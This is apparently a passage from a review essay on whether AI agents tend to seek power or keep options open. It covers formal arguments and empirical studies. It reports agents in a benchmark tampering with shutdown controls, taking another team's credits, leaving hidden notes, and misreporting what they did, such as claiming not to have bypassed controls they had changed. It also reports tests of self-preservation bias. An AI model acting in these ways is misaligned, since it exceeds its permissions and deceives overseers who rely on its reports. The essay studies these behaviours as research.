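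Each day in Gallow's example, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If she settles on a whole plan at the start, every plan except taking the first prize begins with waiting. If she decides day by day, she compares the first prize with the best of the later ones, which is probably better. With ten prizes whose values come from the same distribution, she waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

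Gallow gives several reasons why this doesn't show that Sia would disempower humanity:

- Being more likely to do one thing than another doesn't make it likely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.
- A future without people may contain fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on Sia.
- A bias towards acts that allow more choices isn't a bias towards acts that guarantee them. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she picks a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to choose safety.

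The roulette example shows that keeping options open can conflict with survival. But in that example the safe option leaves no further choices, whereas an agent that stays alive usually has more decisions to make. So whether Sia would protect herself depends on how one describes her situation, which is largely Gallow's point.

### When one position gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends part of the thesis against Gallow and against an earlier statement of Thorstad's case, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can choose from. A lottery gives each final outcome a probability. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function and gives zero probability to valuing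 all outcomes equally. Tarsney then compares two positions, A and B, in four ways.

| A has more power than B by | Condition | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set, not on its edge | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A |
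| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose A |

With inclusion, the agent loses nothing by choosing A, and some utility functions rank one of A's extra lotteries highest. With interiority, A always offers a slightly better version of B's best lottery, with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. An all-purpose resource such as money might give an agent this kind of advantage.

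Extra lotteries may not make an option more likely to be chosen if it includes the other option's lotteries only after relabelling. Suppose B offers a single lottery with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns B's lottery into the first of A's, so A has more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second chooses B, and one with the opposite preference chooses A. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

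Gallow warns that a thesis about power is uninteresting if power just means an ability to pursue one's ends that has no downside, since an ability to dance the Macarena with no downside can't hurt either. Tarsney replies that the results also bear on what agents will risk for power. If A is better than B by interiority, any random agent will almost certainly accept some small enough risk of a bad outcome for the chance to reach A. Inclusion also applies to survival, provided a living agent could produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

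Like Oberman's ranking of states, the four comparisons leave many pairs unranked, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one of them, and the other nine are then equally likely. In position B, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from A and 11/12 from B, so it prefers A. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 gets 1/9 from A and 1/4 from B, so it prefers B. Distributions of goals close to either case satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions, so neither position can rank higher for random agents in general. POWER ranks every pair of positions, but only once someone has chosen a distribution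 of goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be more predictive if some future agents have a good chance of dominating everyone else. The theory is less predictive in a world like the present one, where seeking power carries great risks and rules out some good outcomes, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

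Even absolute power in this sense needn't reduce anyone else's power. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Tarsney doesn't settle when agents have reason to disempower others, but notes that when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power at least partly limits the others'.

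## Measuring the tendency in language models

Counting goals can't show what trained agents will do, so researchers have tested the agents directly. They can ask a language model questions about its goals, or give it a task and watch what it does. Asking takes much less work, and the best-known large-scale attempt at it dates from 2022.

### Asking the model

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues had a language model write about 1,000 test questions for each of more than 100 traits. Many of the traits are personas. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which reuses the collection, reports that each persona has 500 statements that someone with the trait would agree with and 500 that they would disagree with. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) gives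 "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" as an example of an "agree" statement for agreeableness.

Each prompt contains one statement and the question of whether the model would say something like it. The model answers Yes or No. The simplest score is the share of answers that fit the trait. If a model answers Yes to 400 of the 500 "agree" statements and No to 350 of the 500 "disagree" statements, it scores 75%. A model that always answers Yes scores 50%, because only its answers to the "agree" statements fit the trait.

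A finer score uses logits, the numbers from which a model computes the probability of each possible answer. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) subtract the other answer's logit from the logit of the answer that fits the trait. If the difference is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and if it is 2, the model gives the fitting answer over the other about 88% of the time. This score also shows changes too small to turn a No into a Yes.

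*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses 26 persona sets, one of which, "optionality-preservation", is about keeping options open. The study examines how easily one can change a model's answers, so its correlations don't show how strongly any model agrees with the statements in that set.

A high score on such a set would show that a model, when asked, presents a character that likes to keep its options open. Comparing scores could also show that one version of a model presents this character more strongly than another. But POWER-seeking is a comparison between actions in a particular situation, and a general statement of preference doesn't specify the actions or the situation. For example, a robot that spares a vase and a robot that avoids shutdown could both agree with the same statement about keeping options open.

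The word "optionality" is also ambiguous. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses it for being in a state "from which more future goals remain attainable", and explains that this tracks POWER, not the number of reachable states. A model's "Yes" to a question about optionality may refer to neither of these.

Some questions deal more directly with power over people. In one that Tan and colleagues reproduce, a healthcare team wants the model's input on life-and-death decisions, a role that would give the model much power and influence in the medical industry. The model can welcome the role or ask for a lesser, advisory one. But the welcoming answer includes the justification that the power would make fair care possible, so a model might choose it because it sounds helpful.

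Models also often refuse to answer. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* drew 100 statements for each of 22 personas and kept only those that every tested version of the models answered validly. This makes the comparison between versions fair but excludes the statements that provoke refusals, which may well be the most interesting.

### What changes the answers

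Tan and colleagues tested how reliably they could push these answers in a chosen direction. They used 40 datasets, most of them from the Perez collection, including the sets on power-seeking, wealth-seeking and survival instinct but not the one on optionality. For each question, they recorded a model's internal activity when the prompt ended with the answer that fits the trait and again when it ended with the other answer. The average difference between the two recordings is a steering vector. Adding it to the model's activity should make the fitting answer more likely, and subtracting it should make that answer less likely.

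On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half of the questions. The effect also depended on how the choices were laid out. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the answer matching the trait was A or B and, where it applied, Yes or No, so that neither could dominate the vector. Even so, the models were generally easier to steer towards a trait when the matching answer was Yes. Whether steering worked better towards A or B varied by dataset.

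This is a reason to doubt that all 1,000 answers measure a single inner trait, but it doesn't show that the original scores are wrong. Tan and colleagues distinguish a model's preference for one answer letter from the effect they found, which concerns how far steering moves the answer. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in two quite different models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the questions.

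Bhattarai and Alhanai found that steering works better where a model's internal activity separates the two kinds of answer more cleanly (a correlation of 0.76 across six models). Traits close to power-seeking do not seem to be among the easiest to steer. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) steered a small Llama chat model on seven behaviours. With the most effective method, the model gave the intended answer to 90% of questions about accepting changes to its goals, but only to 64% of those about survival and 62% of those about wealth, where guessing would give 50%. All three steering studies measure how easily a model's answers change, not its options or power.

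### Comparing statements with choices

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, provide one check on whether models' stated attitudes match their choices. They used first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character to train four models to be averse to risking resources, on the theory that such an AI would accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on a rebellion. They then gave the models questions from eight of the Perez sets, as well as choices between gambles.

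Where the training worked, the models chose safer gambles and also described themselves as more risk-averse. So questionnaire answers can change along with choices, at least when the training and the questionnaire describe the trait in much the same terms and the gambles are for imaginary money.

The other answers changed less consistently. Power-seeking answers changed only modestly and wealth-seeking answers hardly at all, while survival instinct rose in some models and fell in others. If all three reflected a general wish for useful means, they would probably have moved together more closely. The evidence is weak because the changes were small and the study didn't include the optionality set. But it suggests that researchers should check, across many models, that optionality and power-seeking scores rise and fall together before using the first as a measure of the second.

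*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models' decisions rather than their attitudes. Each of its 1,000 scenarios gives the model a role with a set of benchmark scores, presents a candidate that scores higher on average, and asks whether to switch to the candidate. The scenarios combine 23 role descriptions, 29 ways of presenting the comparison and 55 ways of asking, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. This tests staying in place as one means of keeping options open. But the candidate's advantage is at most 5 percentage points and can be close to zero, in which case a sensible manager might also keep the current system to avoid the trouble of switching. The model also only writes down a decision about an imagined situation.

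### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) examines how agents act in a computer terminal with files, logs, company policies and tools. Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt doesn't mention. The scoring relies mainly on the final state of the files and services, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its reasons.

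| Task | Shortcut | What it keeps or gains |
|---|---|---|
| Submit analyses before a virtual machine is retired | Tamper with the shutdown controls | The machine the agent is using |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over the shift | Leave hidden notes for later sessions | The agent's own continuity |
| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Disable the cost or shutdown controls | The training run |
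| Cover a shortfall in a cloud budget | Take credits from another team | Money |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use another account with higher priority | Computing power |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls | Progress on the rollout |
| Get a ledger through an audit | Move funds into a restricted reserve | A passed audit |

Only the first two shortcuts clearly preserve options for the agent itself. The third protects a process the agent is looking after, and the next two acquire resources. The last two mainly help complete the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that some of their tasks are comparison cases that may not strictly fall under instrumental convergence.

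They ran ten models three times on each of seven tasks under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They counted 86 of these (5.1%) as instrumental behaviour. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The budget shortfall, software rollout and retiring machine tasks accounted for 73, and the other four tasks, including the hidden-notes task, for the remaining 13. The retiring machine and hidden-notes tasks therefore gave quite different results, though they are the two closest to the agent's own options.

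Even the result for the retiring machine is hard to interpret as self-preservation, because that task's scoring also counts forged submissions. A later review of the 86 cases found three in which the agent had taken no shortcut, all from this task.

The conditions reveal more than the overall rate. The counts below follow from the published total and the published differences between conditions.

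| Condition | Positive runs out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open (baseline) | 4 |
| Baseline, but with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, but with a vague policy | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

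Telling agents that the stakes were high made no difference, but leaving them no other way to finish the task raised the rate of shortcut use from 1.9% to 17.6%. When the shortcut was clearly banned and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2%). When the shortcut was permitted, agents almost stopped using it once it no longer helped with the task. This is good evidence that agents take shortcuts because they are useful.

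In 74 of the 83 cases that the review confirmed, the agent had tried the official route first, so the behavior isn't evidence of a standing desire for options or power. In one run where that route was blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team, noting that the finance department could reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

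A follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks supports the same conclusion. With the official route blocked, 13 of 18 runs were positive. This fell to 4 of 18 when the prompt reminded the agent to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, and to the same number when the agent had an approved tool for reporting them. Such a tool would matter to an agent trying to finish its task, but would matter little to one trying to acquire resources.

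The study also compares what agents say with what they do. One Gemini model changed the controls that limit the cost of a training run, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Another described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't conclude that these agents meant to deceive. But if a model can misdescribe what it has just done, its statements about what it would do deserve at least as much caution as its reports of past actions.

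The benchmark measures a model's willingness to take useful shortcuts, some of which preserve options or gain resources. It doesn't measure how many futures an action leaves possible.

### Whether reinforcement learning increases it

If instrumental goals come from optimising for an objective, one might expect reinforcement learning to strengthen them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released versions from many points in its training. They trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code.

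Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these versions the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour.

| Stage of training | Share of responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After answer pairs | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
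| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell. Most of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning is responsible for less of it than the first and third rows suggest. The peak is only six responses higher than the level when reinforcement learning began, and the versions just before and after the peak are much lower. GPT-4o and a second judge also agreed on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version.

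The fall is better supported. The difference between the first and final versions is statistically significant, and the rate also dropped in a larger model of the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. But Alparslan and colleagues limited the length of responses. If later versions reason at greater length, the limit may have cut off more of their answers before any plan appeared.

This rate can fall without a fall in option-keeping. Two of the benchmark's six categories, evading shutdown and self-copying, would help an agent stay in operation. Hacking gains access to systems, and the other three concern deception or hiding unwanted behaviour. The prompts can also be leading. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend and asks for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". The model responds in text and doesn't have to carry out anything it proposes,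 so the study measures how readily it writes about several kinds of misconduct. It doesn't measure options or power separately.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that more reinforcement learning always leads to more instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. Training on long tasks where resources and continued operation help might have a different effect.

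### Estimating empowerment

Empowerment comes closer to measuring options directly. It is the most information that an agent's actions could transmit to its later observations. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) replaces this maximum with the influence of the agent's actual choices. Its "effective empowerment" is how much an observer who already knows the current state learns, on average, about a randomly chosen later state from also knowing the agent's action.

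Computing this measure from text is difficult because many sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues convert observations and actions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. They then train networks to pick out the later observation that belongs to a given moment, both with and without the action as an input. The estimate is how much including the action improves the networks' performance. In small games where the true value can be computed, its rank correlation with the estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94.

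In one game, an agent moves around a grid. Its empowerment is very low when fixed boxes trap it so that it can only move between two squares. Its empowerment is higher when it has an open route, and higher still when it can push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agent has more empowerment when the disks are spread over several rods than when they sit on one, because it has more possible moves. Song and colleagues describe the grid results as measuring the agent's optionality.

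But they mainly propose empowerment as a measure of ability that doesn't require hand-written goals. Across games, web browsing and tool use, agents with more empowerment tended to do better at their tasks. In harder versions of the games, agents fell further short of the maximum possible empowerment, and their rewards also fell. A high score may therefore only mean that an agent is competent. Testing whether it seeks options would require checking whether it gives up some progress on its task to gain more options.

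The definition can also miss power-seeking. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, knowing the action adds nothing to knowing the state, so its effective empowerment there is zero. Song and colleagues gave their agents varying goals in the games, which makes the actions vary too. But an agent that always blocked its own shutdown would score zero at that moment, no matter how many options this kept open.
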